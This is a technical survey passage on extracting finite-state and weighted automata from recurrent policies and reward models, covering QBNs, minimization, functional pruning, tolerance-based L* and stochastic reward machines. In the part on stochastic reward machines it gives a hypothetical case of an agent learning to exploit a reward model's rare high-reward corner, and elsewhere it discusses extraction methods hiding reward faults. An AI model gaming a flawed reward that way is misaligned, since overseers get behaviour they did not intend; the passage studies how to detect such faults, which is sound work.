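Fine-tuning trains the altered network to match the original network's probability for each action. This was much more stable than training it to choose the same action. If the original network gives two actions probabilities of 51% and 49%, training on only the chosen action would exaggerate the small difference between them.

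The result is a Moore machine, because the action depends only on the state the machine has just entered. The transition table contains only transitions from the recorded runs, so many of its entries are blank. Koul and colleagues minimize the machine with a method that Paull and Unger published in 1959 for tables with blank entries. It allows states to merge as long as no recorded entry contradicts the merger. Minimization also merges symbols that always have the same effect.

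### Tests with known machines

Koul and colleagues first tried the method where they knew the right answer. In their Mode Counter environments, the agent must name the current mode, one of four, at every step. It doesn't see the mode, only a number between 0 and 1. On some steps this number lies in the quarter of the range that belongs to the current mode, and on others it is random. There are three versions:

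- In Amnesia, the number always reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory.
- In Blind, the number never reveals the mode, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps.
- In Tracker, the number reveals the mode only when a new mode begins, and a mode can last several steps. The agent has to remember the mode and count how long it has lasted.

Koul and colleagues tried four combinations of code sizes on each version. In 11 of the 12 cases, extraction and minimization produced the true minimal machine, with four states for Amnesia and ten for each of the others. The exception was Tracker with four units in each code, where accuracy was 98% and minimization reduced the machine only from 58 states to 50. The network performed perfectly with either QBN inserted alone, so the small errors of the two had combined. A 2% error rate thus produced a machine with five times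 as many states as necessary, much as a few wrong answers inflate the machines that L* builds.

They also trained a network with ten hidden units on each Tomita grammar. These networks read 0s and 1s directly, so they needed only the hidden-state QBN. The table shows the number of states before and after minimization, and the accuracy of the extracted machine where it was below 100%.

| Grammar | True states | Code of 8 units | Code of 16 units |
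|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only 1s | 2 | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| 2: repetitions of 10 | 3 | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 |
| 3: no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 4: no 000 | 4 | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 |
| 5: even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 192 → 115 (96%) | 316 → 4 |
| 6: the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 100 → 12 (98%) | 518 → 11 (99%) |
| 7: at most four runs, in the order 0s, 1s, 0s, 1s | 5 | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |

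On grammar 6 the original network was only 99% accurate, so even a perfect extraction might not have produced the three-state machine. On grammar 5 the original network made no errors on the test strings, and the errors came from the QBN. Its eight units can represent 6,561 codes, far more than four states require, so the problem was what the QBN learned rather than the size of the code. Weiss and colleagues used L* to recover the correct machine for all seven grammars, though from much larger networks.

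Of the seven grammars, only 5 and 6 have machines that are permutation automata, the type on which Allchin's policies failed. If rounding puts the network in the wrong state of such a machine, no later symbol can correct the mistake, though another error might. In the other five grammars, a later symbol can take the right and wrong states to the same state, which removes the error. A QBN would probably have the same difficulty with the Moving task, whose machine is also a permutation automaton.

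These accuracy figures are also coarse, because each test used only 100 strings. A machine that is wrong on 1% of strings has about a 37% chance of making no error on such a test.

### Atari policies

Koul and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning on six Atari games, using deterministic versions in which the same actions always lead to the same frames. The hidden state had 32 numbers. The code that replaced it was longer, with 64 or 128 units, and the only restriction was that each unit could take three values. To make the recorded runs more varied, they let the trained policy play for a random number of steps and then chose actions at random 30% of the time.

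The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes. The two columns of states give the numbers before and after minimization.

| Game | Original score | Score with QBNs, fine-tuned | States before | States after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
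| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

A code of 64 units has about 3.4 × 10^30 possible values, but the Pong policy used fewer than 400 of them. The smallest minimal machine has three states, one per action, and ten symbols. Each symbol leads to the same next state whatever the current state is, so the current frame alone determines the action. Koul and colleagues concluded that this policy needs no memory.

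In Freeway and Bowling, every frame becomes the same symbol, which means the policy ignores the screen. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy takes an initial series of actions and then repeats a fixed loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play.

The Breakout policy lost almost half its score. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The altered network never pressed it and ran out of time. Situations like this were rare in the recorded runs, and the QBNs reproduced them badly. Fine-tuning had already raised the score from 25–85 points to around 400, but it used the same recorded runs.

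A QBN trained to reproduce typical hidden vectors could lose the part of a reward model's memory that causes a rare fault.

### What minimization hides

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) found that the minimal machines were hard to interpret. A minimal state for Pong or Bowling can cover frames from quite different situations, since minimization checks only that the merged states produce the recorded actions. Such a state may have no meaning in terms of the game.

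They start instead from the machine before minimization and simplify only the way it is drawn, using four interpretable reductions:

- A chain of states without branches becomes a single arrow with a number for its length.
- A loop that the policy always passes through a fixed number of times becomes part of such a chain.
- Several symbols that lead from one state to the same next state share one arrow.
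- Periods at the start or end of a game in which actions have no effect become one arrow.

None of these affects the machine's behavior. The states that remain are mostly decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. The machine for one Pong policy had a single decision point, which it reached once per round and from which it entered one of three loops. To find what distinguished the branches, Danesh and colleagues compared frames that led to different loops and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference. The ball's position differed very slightly between these frames, because the ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds.

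That difference seemed to have no strategic value, so they tested whether the policy needed the decision. Their test, functional pruning, takes each decision point in turn and removes its branches one at a time, starting with the least used. When the machine would have taken a removed branch, it takes the most frequently used branch instead. If the score stays within a set tolerance, they leave the branch out; otherwise, they restore it.

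The table gives the number of states and the score for five machines, with the number of decision points in brackets.

| Policy | Before minimization | After functional pruning | Minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, smaller codes | 383 (0), score 21 | 383 (0), score 21 | 3 states, score 21 |
| Pong, larger codes | 384 (2), score 21 | 271 (0), score 21 | 4 states, score 21 |
| Space Invaders, smaller codes | 1,700 (102), score 1,820 | 1,314 (0), score 1,820 | 30 states, score 1,820 |
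| Lunar Lander, smaller feature code | 1,426 (195), score 180 | 1,387 (184), score 172 | 41 states, score 165 |
| Lunar Lander, larger feature code | 1,389 (249), score 205 | 1,321 (230), score 197 | 19 states, score 147 |

In all seven Atari games studied, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, so each policy could have played a fixed sequence of actions without looking at the screen. Earlier studies had highlighted the parts of the screen that Atari policies respond to, which could easily have led readers to conclude that the policies needed this information to play well.

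The approach worked best on two small control tasks with random starting positions. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, the pruned machine mostly alternates between pushing left and pushing right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold, a sensible rule that anyone can check. In Lunar Lander, pruning removed few decision points, and the machines remained too large to describe concisely. On Atari games with added randomness, the machines mostly consisted of many sequences that hardly overlapped. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the method may be inadequate there, or that the policies may have memorised many sequences and follow whichever is closest.

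### Several machines for one behaviour

Two machines extracted from the same Pong policy both score 21. One has 383 states and a fixed sequence of actions, which suggests that the policy needs no observations. The minimal machine has three states and its actions depend on the current frame, which suggests that the policy needs no memory.

Both descriptions fit because the table is nearly empty. With 383 states and 369 symbols, it has about 141,000 entries, and a policy that repeatedly plays similar rounds probably fills only several hundred of them. If almost every step has its own symbol, the symbol alone identifies the step and therefore the action, so minimization can remove the memory.

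A constructed version of the Key task shows the same effect. Suppose every recorded episode is o k o t t, with rewards 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Three different Mealy machines reproduce these rewards. One has a single state and gives 1 for every t. Another counts steps and gives 1 from the fourth step onward. The third is the correct machine, with the states N and K. Minimization would yield the first, because it has the fewest states. Adding the sequence o t o o would distinguish all three, which give 0 1 0 0, 0 0 0 1 and 0 0 0 0 respectively.

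Blank entries also mean there may be no unique smallest machine. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees uniqueness only when every continuation has a known answer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, analyse this for policies that imitate an expert. They call two histories compatible if the expert acts the same way after both, and still does after every continuation that can follow both. Compatibility is not transitive, so A can be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C conflict.

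In the Key task, let A be a history without the key and C a history with it. They conflict because t earns 0 after A and 1 after C. Let B be a history that includes the key but ends in a corner from which no recorded trajectory reached the treasure, so B is compatible with both. Minimization may group B with A, and the resulting machine would then show an agent losing its key by walking into a corner. This machine would fit the recorded data but might not match the network's behavior.

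The same freedom may explain the losses on Lunar Lander. Minimization should not change a machine's behaviour, yet the scores fell from 180 to 165 and from 205 to 147. Lunar Lander episodes vary at random, so new episodes probably reach entries that were blank in the table, where the minimal machine's behaviour depends on which states were merged. In the deterministic Atari games the same sequences recur, and minimization did not lower the scores. Some of the difference on Lunar Lander may also be noise.

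A machine that reproduces all the recorded rewards may still predict the wrong ones for new sequences that an agent produces later. When two machines fit the same records, researchers can look for a physically possible sequence on which they disagree and run the network on it.

### Later uses of discrete memory

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) use QBNs to obtain policies they can verify. They combine the extracted machine with a model of the environment, and a program calculates whether the combination meets a requirement, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9. If it doesn't, they either enlarge the code or retrain the network on the situations that caused the failure.

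*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot et al., 2026) lists three limitations of QBNs: the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of units, the transitions cannot be random, and straight-through gradients are biased. The paper's replacement stores memory as one of a fixed number of states, and the researcher sets that number directly. During training, Gumbel softmax replaces the hard choice of state with a mixture of states, and a parameter gradually brings the mixture closer to a single state.

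They train this new network to imitate the recorded actions of the original policy, without access to its hidden vectors. To get the machine, they feed the new network every combination of state and observation. This fills the whole table, but the entries for combinations that never occurred are guesses. On seven planning problems, the extracted machines had three states on average and usually performed almost as well as the original policies. On a drone problem with 520,000 environment states, for example, the policy scored 0.61 and the three-state machine scored 0.58.

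The gap was larger when one policy had to handle many versions of an environment, and on one such problem it grew as the original policy improved. An imitator with continuous memory performed about as well as the original policy, so the small number of states caused the gap. A machine can therefore be small because the researcher limited the number of states, even if the network uses more. A three-state limit on a model of the Timer task would produce a three-state machine, however many of the 51 clock values the model had learned.

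*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) gradually pushes a machine's probabilistic transitions towards deterministic ones, and also extracts machines by grouping similar hidden states. It proves results about the extracted machines, but notes that these carry over to the original networks only under additional conditions. Formal verification has the same limitation. Even if a program proves that an extracted reward machine never gives reward for treasure without the key, the original reward model could still do so.

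Li and colleagues train a policy with discrete memory from the start, using straight-through gradients, and compare the memory it uses with the theoretical minimum. The two matched closely in some tasks, but long delays caused problems. On a benchmark that requires remembering a cue, none of the 32 networks that had to store two or three bits for 100 steps passed their test. This result fits Koul and colleagues' experience with Atari, and suggests that for tasks that require long memory, it is safer to train an ordinary recurrent network first and insert QBNs afterwards.

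### Adapting the method to a reward model

No published study appears to have inserted QBNs into a reward model trained on human judgments or return labels. The closest study that predicts rewards is *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), which converts the hidden states of a trained recurrent network into discrete ones, then trains new networks to predict the next observation and the reward from them. The adaptation that follows is therefore derived from the policy studies and the structure of Early and colleagues' CSC Instance Space LSTM, and no experiment has tested it.

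The hidden-state QBN has to encode all of the network's memory. Koul and colleagues used GRUs, which carry only the hidden state from step to step. For an LSTM, the QBN should encode the cell state as well. When Li and colleagues attached a discrete code to a GRU but left its continuous hidden state in place, the code contained only 1.06 of the two bits of memory that the task required, because the hidden state carried the rest.

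The number of units limits the number of states. One unit is enough in principle for the Key task, while the Timer, Charger and Moving tasks need at least four, which provide 81 codes. The results on grammar 5 suggest using many more units than the minimum.

The feature QBN would derive the alphabet from distinctions that the network itself makes, so nobody would have to choose it beforehand. But each symbol would be an unnamed row of −1s, 0s and 1s. For a navigation task, a person could colour each point of the unit square by its code and see whether the treasure zone and the key zone stand out. Interpreting the symbols would be much harder for a task with images or many sensors.

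The position of the feature QBN also matters because of the skip connection to the head. If the QBN comes before the skip connection branches off, the head and the LSTM both receive the decoded features. The reward then depends only on the old state q and the symbol σ, so the result is a Mealy machine. If D_h and D_f are the decoders for the memory and the features, the machine is

τ(q, σ) = the code of δ′(D_h(q), D_f(σ))

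ρ(q, σ) = R′(D_f(σ), D_h(τ(q, σ)))

where R′ uses only the part of the decoded memory that belongs to h. If the QBN affects only the LSTM's input, the head still reads the exact features. Each transition then has a whole reward function attached to it, as in the general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues, and a reader would have to interpret these functions as well. Without a skip connection the result is a Moore machine, as it was for the policies.

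These equations give a value for every combination of a recorded state and a recorded symbol, so the table has no blanks, although the values for combinations that never occurred are no more trustworthy than the network's outputs on impossible words. The altered network also follows the machine exactly, whereas an ordinary trained network satisfies the conditions for a partition only roughly. Any error in the description is therefore a difference between the altered network and the original.

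Fine-tuning should make this difference small. The counterpart to matching action probabilities is matching the original network's reward at every step:

Σ_t ( r̂_t − r′_t )²

where r′_t is the reward predicted by the original network and r̂_t the reward predicted by the altered one. It would be a mistake to fine-tune on the return labels instead. That could correct some of the original network's errors, which would improve the match with the task but conceal the errors that the extraction is supposed to reveal. It could also introduce new errors that cancel out in the sum.

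Even with the right target, an average can hide rare differences, as happened with Breakout. Suppose the original Key model wrongly gives a reward of 1 on ten steps of one trajectory in a thousand, and the altered network gives 0 there. Over the 100,000 steps in those thousand trajectories, the mean squared difference is 0.0001, a tenth of the model's own reward error. Adding varied trajectories to the recorded runs, as Koul and colleagues did with random actions, would help, as would reporting the largest difference along with the average.

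Rounding can also remove a fault, such as the Key network's drift from "no key" to "key". With a QBN in the loop, a small movement within a region has no lasting effect because the decoder returns the same vector for that region at every step, so the drift might never reach the boundary. Detecting the change would require running both networks on the same long trajectories and comparing their rewards.

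Functional pruning is also risky for reward models. It removes the least used branches first and keeps each removal if the average score barely falls, so it could delete a rare path where the model rewards the wrong behaviour. A safer version would restore any branch whose removal noticeably changed even one reward.

The rewards need rounding before minimization, because otherwise tiny differences in output would keep states separate. Lu and Liu (2019), in *A2*, faced a similar problem with a GRU that controls an underwater platform by applying continuous forces, so they trained a QBN for the outputs as well. With three units, which allow 27 different actions, the platform's penalties nearly doubled. With four units, which allow 81, the penalties rose by about 10% after fine-tuning, and by about 12% once the hidden-state QBN was added.

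Lu and Liu also changed how they trained the hidden-state QBN. Because the network passes its memory through the QBN at every step, small errors can build up, so they penalised the error after two passes as well as after one:

L = ‖h − b(h)‖ + 10 ‖h − b(b(h))‖

Their network produced 16,931 distinct hidden codes in 80,000 steps, which minimization reduced to 114 states. They could not interpret a machine of that size, so they kept only the six states that appeared in at least 17 of 20 episodes. That filter is suitable for finding a controller's general strategy, but in a reward model it would discard the states that appear only in unusual trajectories. The penalty on repeated passes could be more useful for a Timer model, whose memory passes through the QBN 50 times before the reward changes.

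Another option is to train the agent on the altered network's rewards. The machine would then describe the reward in use, and differences from the original network would no longer make that description wrong. The agent could still reach positions whose feature code never appeared in the recorded runs. The table has no column for such a code, so a program could flag it immediately and ask a person to check the reward.

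## Machines that output numeric rewards

L* can find the Key machine by asking whether the last reward was above 0.5, because the true rewards are 0 and 1. In the Charger task, a treasure step can earn any of 51 amounts, so using the same threshold would discard most of what the network has learned. The threshold can also hide errors. Some of Early and colleagues' Lunar Lander models predicted negative rewards, which the true rule never gives, and offset them with larger positive ones, so the sums were still about right. A yes-or-no machine would treat a reward of −0.3 the same as 0.

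Using the exact numbers creates too many states. Suppose the Key model predicts 0.98 for a treasure step after k o, 1.01 after k o o and 0.99 after k o o o. If every difference counts, these three histories need three states, and L* keeps adding states for as long as it runs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that a recurrent network can reach an unlimited number of hidden vectors, and so can produce an unlimited number of outputs.

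Rounding the outputs keeps the number of distinct values finite, but it can separate close values that fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, rounding to one decimal separates 0.94 from 0.96 but groups 0.96 with 1.04. Weiss and colleagues instead treat two numbers as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance t.

### Merging histories within a tolerance

Their networks are language models, which predict the probability of each possible next symbol. Each state of the extracted machine stores a list of these probabilities. For a reward model, each state would instead store the reward for each possible next symbol (k, t or o), as in a Mealy machine. The method should carry over because it does not require the numbers to be probabilities, but the experiments cover only language models.

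The observation table starts with one column per symbol, so that each row begins with the full list for one history. Two rows match if they differ by at most t in every column. The rest resembles ordinary L*, but a match is no longer transitive. In a worked example with t = 0.1, the histories aa, aaa and b have the values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in one column. The history aaa matches both of the others, but aa and b do not match each other. To form states, the algorithm goes through four steps:

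1. Group the rows through chains of matches, so that aa, aaa and b start in one group.
2. Split any group in which the same symbol leads two members to different groups.
3. Split any group that contains two members that do not match. Here aa and aaa stay together and b leaves.
4. Repeat step 2, because the splits in step 3 may have separated the destinations of some transitions.

A state's output is the average over its histories, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each one. A reward model doesn't assign these probabilities, so the weights would have to come from elsewhere, such as the recorded trajectories. To answer an equivalence query, the algorithm samples up to 500 sequences from the network and up to 500 from the hypothesis, and compares the network with the hypothesis after every symbol.

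Weiss and colleagues tested this method on two-layer LSTMs. On probabilistic versions of the seven Tomita grammars, it recovered the correct structure every time, in about a minute each. The table shows some of the other results, and its last column gives the share of positions at which the machine and the network disagreed about the most likely next symbol. The SPiCe languages come from a sequence-prediction competition, and some of them are samples of real text, software or biological data.

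| Language | Tolerance | States extracted | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 9 states | 0.1 | 9 | 0% |
| Cycle of 5 states | 0.1 | 5 | 0% |
| Parity of 0s and of 1s (4 states) | 0.1 | 4 | 0% |
| SPiCe 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 37.6% |
| SPiCe 1 | 0.05 | 152 | 9.3% |
| SPiCe 2 | 0.1 | 962 | 8.0% |
| SPiCe 10 | 0.1 | 4,987 | 65.1% |

The method narrowly succeeded on the parity language, because the probabilities of its states differ by exactly 0.1, the size of the tolerance. On SPiCe 1, a tolerance of 0.1 led the method to accept a machine with a single state. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the method accepts a machine too quickly. On seven of the ten SPiCe languages, the table grew almost to its limit of 5,000 rows and nearly every row became a state.

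If the extraction stops early, the machine still agrees with the network to within t on every history in the table and on each possible next symbol. For a reward model, this would limit the largest error, but only on the histories in the table.

In most of the SPiCe runs, the algorithm also ignored continuations with a probability below 0.01. Weiss and colleagues explain that a network never quite learns a probability of zero, and that impossible symbols lead to "junk" states. For a reward model, this filter would remove rare behaviour as well as impossible movements.

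### Why tolerance saves little in the Charger task

The exact Charger machine has 51 states, one for each charge level. Five states are not enough even if every reward may be off by 0.1. Five outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) would cover the whole range from 0 to 1, but each state must also have one fixed destination on c. Suppose the lowest state covers levels 0 to 10. If c leads back to it, the agent can charge forever and the machine still outputs 0.1 at the treasure. If c always leads to the next state, four charging steps bring the machine to the top state, which outputs 0.9 at the treasure when the true reward is 0.08.

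A machine that stays within 0.1 of the true reward on every sequence needs at least 41 states. To see this, suppose that such a machine reads c repeatedly and is in the same state after m steps as after n steps, where m is smaller than n.

1. Let d = n − m. From the shared state, d more c's lead back to the same state. The machine is therefore in that state after m, m + d, m + 2d, … charging steps.
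2. In that state it has a single output for t. Call it r.
3. After m charging steps the true reward is at most 0.02m, so r can be at most 0.02m + 0.1.
4. The series m, m + d, m + 2d, … eventually passes 50, where the true reward is 1, so r must be at least 0.9.
5. Both conditions can hold only if 0.02m + 0.1 ≥ 0.9, which means that m is at least 40.

Two charge counts can therefore share a state only if both are at least 40, so the machine needs at least 41 states, one for each count from 0 to 40. This is also enough, because the machine can keep levels 0 to 39 separate and merge levels 40 to 50 into one state that loops on c and outputs a reward of 0.9 for t.

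The argument never needs a sequence longer than 80 c's and one t, so the limit of 100 steps per episode does not weaken it. Adding the few o's that an agent needs to travel between the zones makes no difference either, because two histories in the same state stay together whatever follows. For other tolerances e, the same reasoning gives one more than the smallest whole number m for which 0.02m ≥ 1 − 2e:

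| Allowed error in each reward | States needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51 |
| 0.02 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 1 |

Weiss and colleagues' algorithm would have the same problem. With t = 0.1, step 3 divides the charge levels into blocks of up to six. In every block except the last, c moves the highest level into the next block, while the others stay in the same block. Step 4 splits off that highest level, then the one below it, until each level has its own state. Only the last block stays whole, because its levels never leave it. On a perfect Charger model, the method should therefore end with roughly 45 states.

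### Weighted automata

These machines need so many states because they are in exactly one state at a time. A weighted automaton spreads its memory over all its states by giving each one a number, called a weight. It consists of an initial vector α with one weight per state, a square matrix A_σ for each symbol σ, and a final vector β. Each symbol multiplies the current vector by its matrix, and the final vector turns the result into a single number:

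f(σ_1 σ_2 … σ_k) = α · A_{σ_1} · A_{σ_2} · … · A_{σ_k} · β

For the Charger task, let f(w) be the reward that a treasure step would earn right after the word w. Without the ceiling on the charge, two states are enough. Writing matrices row by row, with a semicolon between the rows:

- α = (1, 0) and β = (0, 1)
- A_c = (1, 0.02; 0, 1)
- A_t = A_o = (1, 0; 0, 1), which leaves the vector unchanged

On c c o c, the vector goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.02), (1, 0.04), (1, 0.04) and (1, 0.06), and f is 0.06. The second weight is the charge, which can grow without limit, so no machine with a finite number of separate states can track it. A third state could hold the return if each t added the current charge to it.

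The ceiling removes this advantage if the rewards must be exact. For each charge level, list the rewards that a treasure step would earn after 0, 1, 2, … further charging steps. None of these 51 lists is a weighted sum of the others, so a weighted automaton needs 51 states as well. With a tolerance of 0.1, however, three states are enough. Let the first weight always be 1, and let the other two, u and v, start at 1 and 0. Each c replaces them as follows:

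u → 0.97 (u cos 0.04 − v sin 0.04)

v → 0.97 (u sin 0.04 + v cos 0.04)

The output is 1 − u − 0.6v, and it stays within 0.1 of the true reward however long the agent charges:

| Charging steps | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three-state automaton | 0 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 1.09 |

This automaton has 38 fewer states than the smallest deterministic machine with the same tolerance, but it is much harder to understand. The pair (u, v) spirals in towards zero, and nothing in the matrices corresponds to "fully charged", so a reader could not tell from them that the true reward stops rising after 50 steps.

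Even the two-state automaton is readable only because its weights were chosen to have a meaning. Changing it to α = (2, 1), β = (−1, 2) and A_c = (1.02, 0.02; −0.02, 0.98), with A_t and A_o unchanged, gives an automaton that assigns every word the same value as the original, but neither weight is the charge. Unlike the smallest deterministic machine, the smallest weighted automaton is unique only up to an invertible linear map, so its states may be arbitrary mixtures of the meaningful quantities. The hidden state of a recurrent reward model has the same kind of freedom, which extraction was supposed to remove.

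### Regression from hidden states to weights

L* can also learn weighted automata if its test for closedness is changed. The row of an extended history then only has to be a weighted sum of the rows of existing states, instead of matching one of them. *Learning Weighted Automata over Principal Ideal Domains (2019)* uses an example with a one-letter alphabet, in which a word of j letters has the value 2^j − 1 (0, 1, 3, 7, 15, and so on).

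With the empty word as the only column, the rows for the empty word, a and aa are 0, 1 and 3. L* can treat the row for aa as three times the row for a, which predicts 9 for aaa, but the true value is 7. The counterexample adds new columns, and the rows become (0, 1, 3, 7), (1, 3, 7, 15) and (3, 7, 15, 31). The third row equals three times the second minus twice the first, so two states are enough. After aa, the automaton has a weight of 3 on the state for a and −2 on the state for the empty word, which doesn't correspond to any ordinary description of a situation.

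*An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages (2024)* keeps the machine deterministic and, with enough observations, reproduces the target's weights exactly. A trained network requires a method that tolerates approximation, because the network's small errors prevent almost every new row from being an exact weighted sum.

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a singular value decomposition, which measures how strongly the rows vary in each independent direction. The method ignores directions weaker than a threshold. The threshold starts high, and the method lowers it whenever the same counterexample appears twice, because the repeat means that the automaton ignored it.

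To search for counterexamples, they fit a regression p that predicts the automaton's vector of weights from the network's hidden vector. This replaces the classifier in Weiss and colleagues' earlier method, which assigned each hidden vector to one state. The search starts with the empty word and repeats these steps:

1. Take the most promising word from a list of candidates and run both the network and the automaton on it. If their outputs differ by 0.05 or more, return the word as a counterexample.
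2. If the regression conflicts with the vectors seen so far, fit it again.
3. Use p to count the earlier words whose predicted weights are close to those of this word. If there are at most M of them, add every one-symbol extension of the word to the list. Otherwise, treat the region as explored.
4. Accept the automaton if the list is empty or the most promising word has more than 20 symbols.

For their main test, Okudono and colleagues generated random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and 4 to 15 symbols, scaled the outputs to lie between 0 and 1, and trained an LSTM on 9,000 words from each. With M = 5, the mean squared difference between the extracted automaton and the network was 0.00044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02. This error is small for most purposes, but it equals one charge level in the Charger task. The extraction took 6,394 seconds on average. A plain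 search through words in order of length had almost the same mean squared error, 0.00042, and took 6,549 seconds. When the plain search examined only a tenth as many words per query, it took 1,778 seconds and its error was almost four times as large.

Regression helped more when the training words left out certain patterns, as trajectories in a physical environment do. In that setting, M = 2 gave the most accurate automata. Okudono and colleagues suggest that a broader search wastes effort on words the network never saw in training, for which its outputs are unpredictable. Some of those words still matter when checking a reward model.

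The extracted automata take about 0.02 milliseconds per word, compared with 30 for the networks, but they are not small. When the original automata had 20 states and 15 symbols, the extracted ones averaged 38.2 states. An automaton with 38 states and 15 symbols has 21,660 numbers in its matrices, while a deterministic machine of the same size has 570 arrows, each with one reward.

In a smaller example, they trained a network on strings of digits and parentheses. A balanced string has the value 1 − (1/2)^N, where N is the depth of nesting, and an unbalanced one has the value 0. With M = 5 the method found a three-state automaton that handles depth 1, and with M = 15 it found a six-state automaton that handles depth 2. If one ignores the tiny weights, the transitions show the nesting clearly, so the extracted automata do preserve some structure.

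The tiny weights matter over long sequences, though. A digit should leave the value unchanged, but the matrices that the method produced for digits change it slightly. Multiplying out the matrices of the three-state automaton gives 0.499 after an opening and a closing parenthesis, which is almost exactly right. After a hundred copies of one digit, the value has fallen to about 0.42. A machine with separate states would not drift in this way.

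### Rewards that vary on the same symbol

An ordinary reward machine has one fixed output per transition, so it cannot match a reward model whose rewards for the same symbols vary with the agent's exact position. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) replaces each fixed output with a probability distribution. In the paper's Mining task, an agent fetches equipment, digs up one of two ores and sells it at a market with changing prices. An ordinary machine would give a reward of 1 for one ore and 1.1 for the other. The stochastic machine has the same five states but draws the reward uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2 for one ore and from 0.9 to 1.3 for the other.

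Their algorithm learns the machine from the rewards an agent receives while exploring. It needs a bound on the noise, 0.2 in this example, and accepts a machine if every observed reward lies within that bound of the transition's average. When a new sequence breaks this rule, the algorithm first tries to shift the averages without changing the transitions. If that fails, it uses a constraint solver to search for a consistent machine with one state, then two, then three, and so on, stopping at the first it finds. Finally, it sets each average to the midpoint between the largest and smallest rewards seen on that transition.

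The method can fail if the range of one reward distribution lies within the range of another. A uniform distribution from 0.1 to 0.2 and one from 0 to 1 have different averages, but every reward from the first could also have come from the second. Corazza and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually finds the right averages if no distribution's range lies within another's.

In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Corazza and colleagues compare their algorithm with that of Xu and colleagues, which assumes exact rewards. On the Mining task and a farming task, the older algorithm kept inferring larger machines to fit the noise until it ran out of time, while the new one learned the best behaviour. They also tried replaying each sequence several times and averaging the rewards. This worked more slowly on Mining and got stuck on the farming task, where the same sequence hardly ever occurred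 twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

To apply this method to a reward model, one would run the network on many trajectories, record the symbols and predicted rewards, and set the bound to the largest acceptable error. A single reward outside the bound forces the machine to change, so the method would detect the Key network's drift if the recorded trajectories included it.

Machine size would be a problem for the Charger task. With a bound of 0.1 and enough long trajectories, the solver would have to rule out every machine with 40 or fewer states before it could succeed. By comparison, the Mining machine has only five states.

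The distributions would also mean something different. Market prices vary whatever the agent does, so only their average affects which behaviour is best. Corazza and colleagues rely on this when they treat two machines with equal averages as equivalent. A trained reward model normally gives the same reward for the same raw trajectory. Its rewards for t vary because t does not record the agent's exact position, which the agent controls. Suppose the Key model gives a reward of 1.4 in one corner of the treasure zone and slightly less than 1 everywhere else, averaging 1. A machine that outputs only the average would look correct, but an agent trained on the model would learn to stay in that corner. For a reward model, the upper end of each range is therefore more informative than the average, and a wide range is a reason to split t into symbols for smaller zones and extract the machine again.

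## Learning the machine directly instead of extracting it

The main alternative to extraction is to give the learner a finite number of states from the start, so that training produces the machine directly and no separate extraction step can distort it. The studies below train on rewards from a simulated environment, labelled strings or the behaviour of an expert, and none uses human judgments.

### Conflicting rewards as evidence of memory

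In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos learn a reward machine from trajectories and the reward at each step, without the labelling function that most earlier methods need. They use reward conflicts, in which the same state, action and next state earn different rewards on different occasions. The current step cannot explain the difference, so the machine must have been in different states.

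Take a small version of the Key task, in a corridor of five cells in the order corner, key, start, middle, treasure. Every episode begins in the start cell, and entering the treasure cell earns 1 if the agent has visited the key cell. Suppose there are two recorded trajectories:

- start, middle, treasure, with a final reward of 0
- start, key, corner, key, start, middle, treasure, with a final reward of 1

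The step from middle to treasure earns 0 in one and 1 in the other, which is a conflict.

To resolve such conflicts, Hyde and Santos write an integer linear program, a set of linear constraints on whole-number variables that standard software can solve. For step n of trajectory m, the variable O_{m,n,i,j} is 1 if the machine moves from state i to state j on that step, and 0 otherwise. The variable I_{s,a,s′,i,j} is 1 if this happens at least once in the data for the raw step (s, a, s′), and I_{s,a,r,s′,i,j} is its counterpart for steps that earn reward r. The constraints are:

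- Σ_{i,j} O_{m,n,i,j} = 1, so each step has one starting state and one ending state.
- Σ_j O_{m,1,1,j} = 1, so every trajectory begins in state 1.
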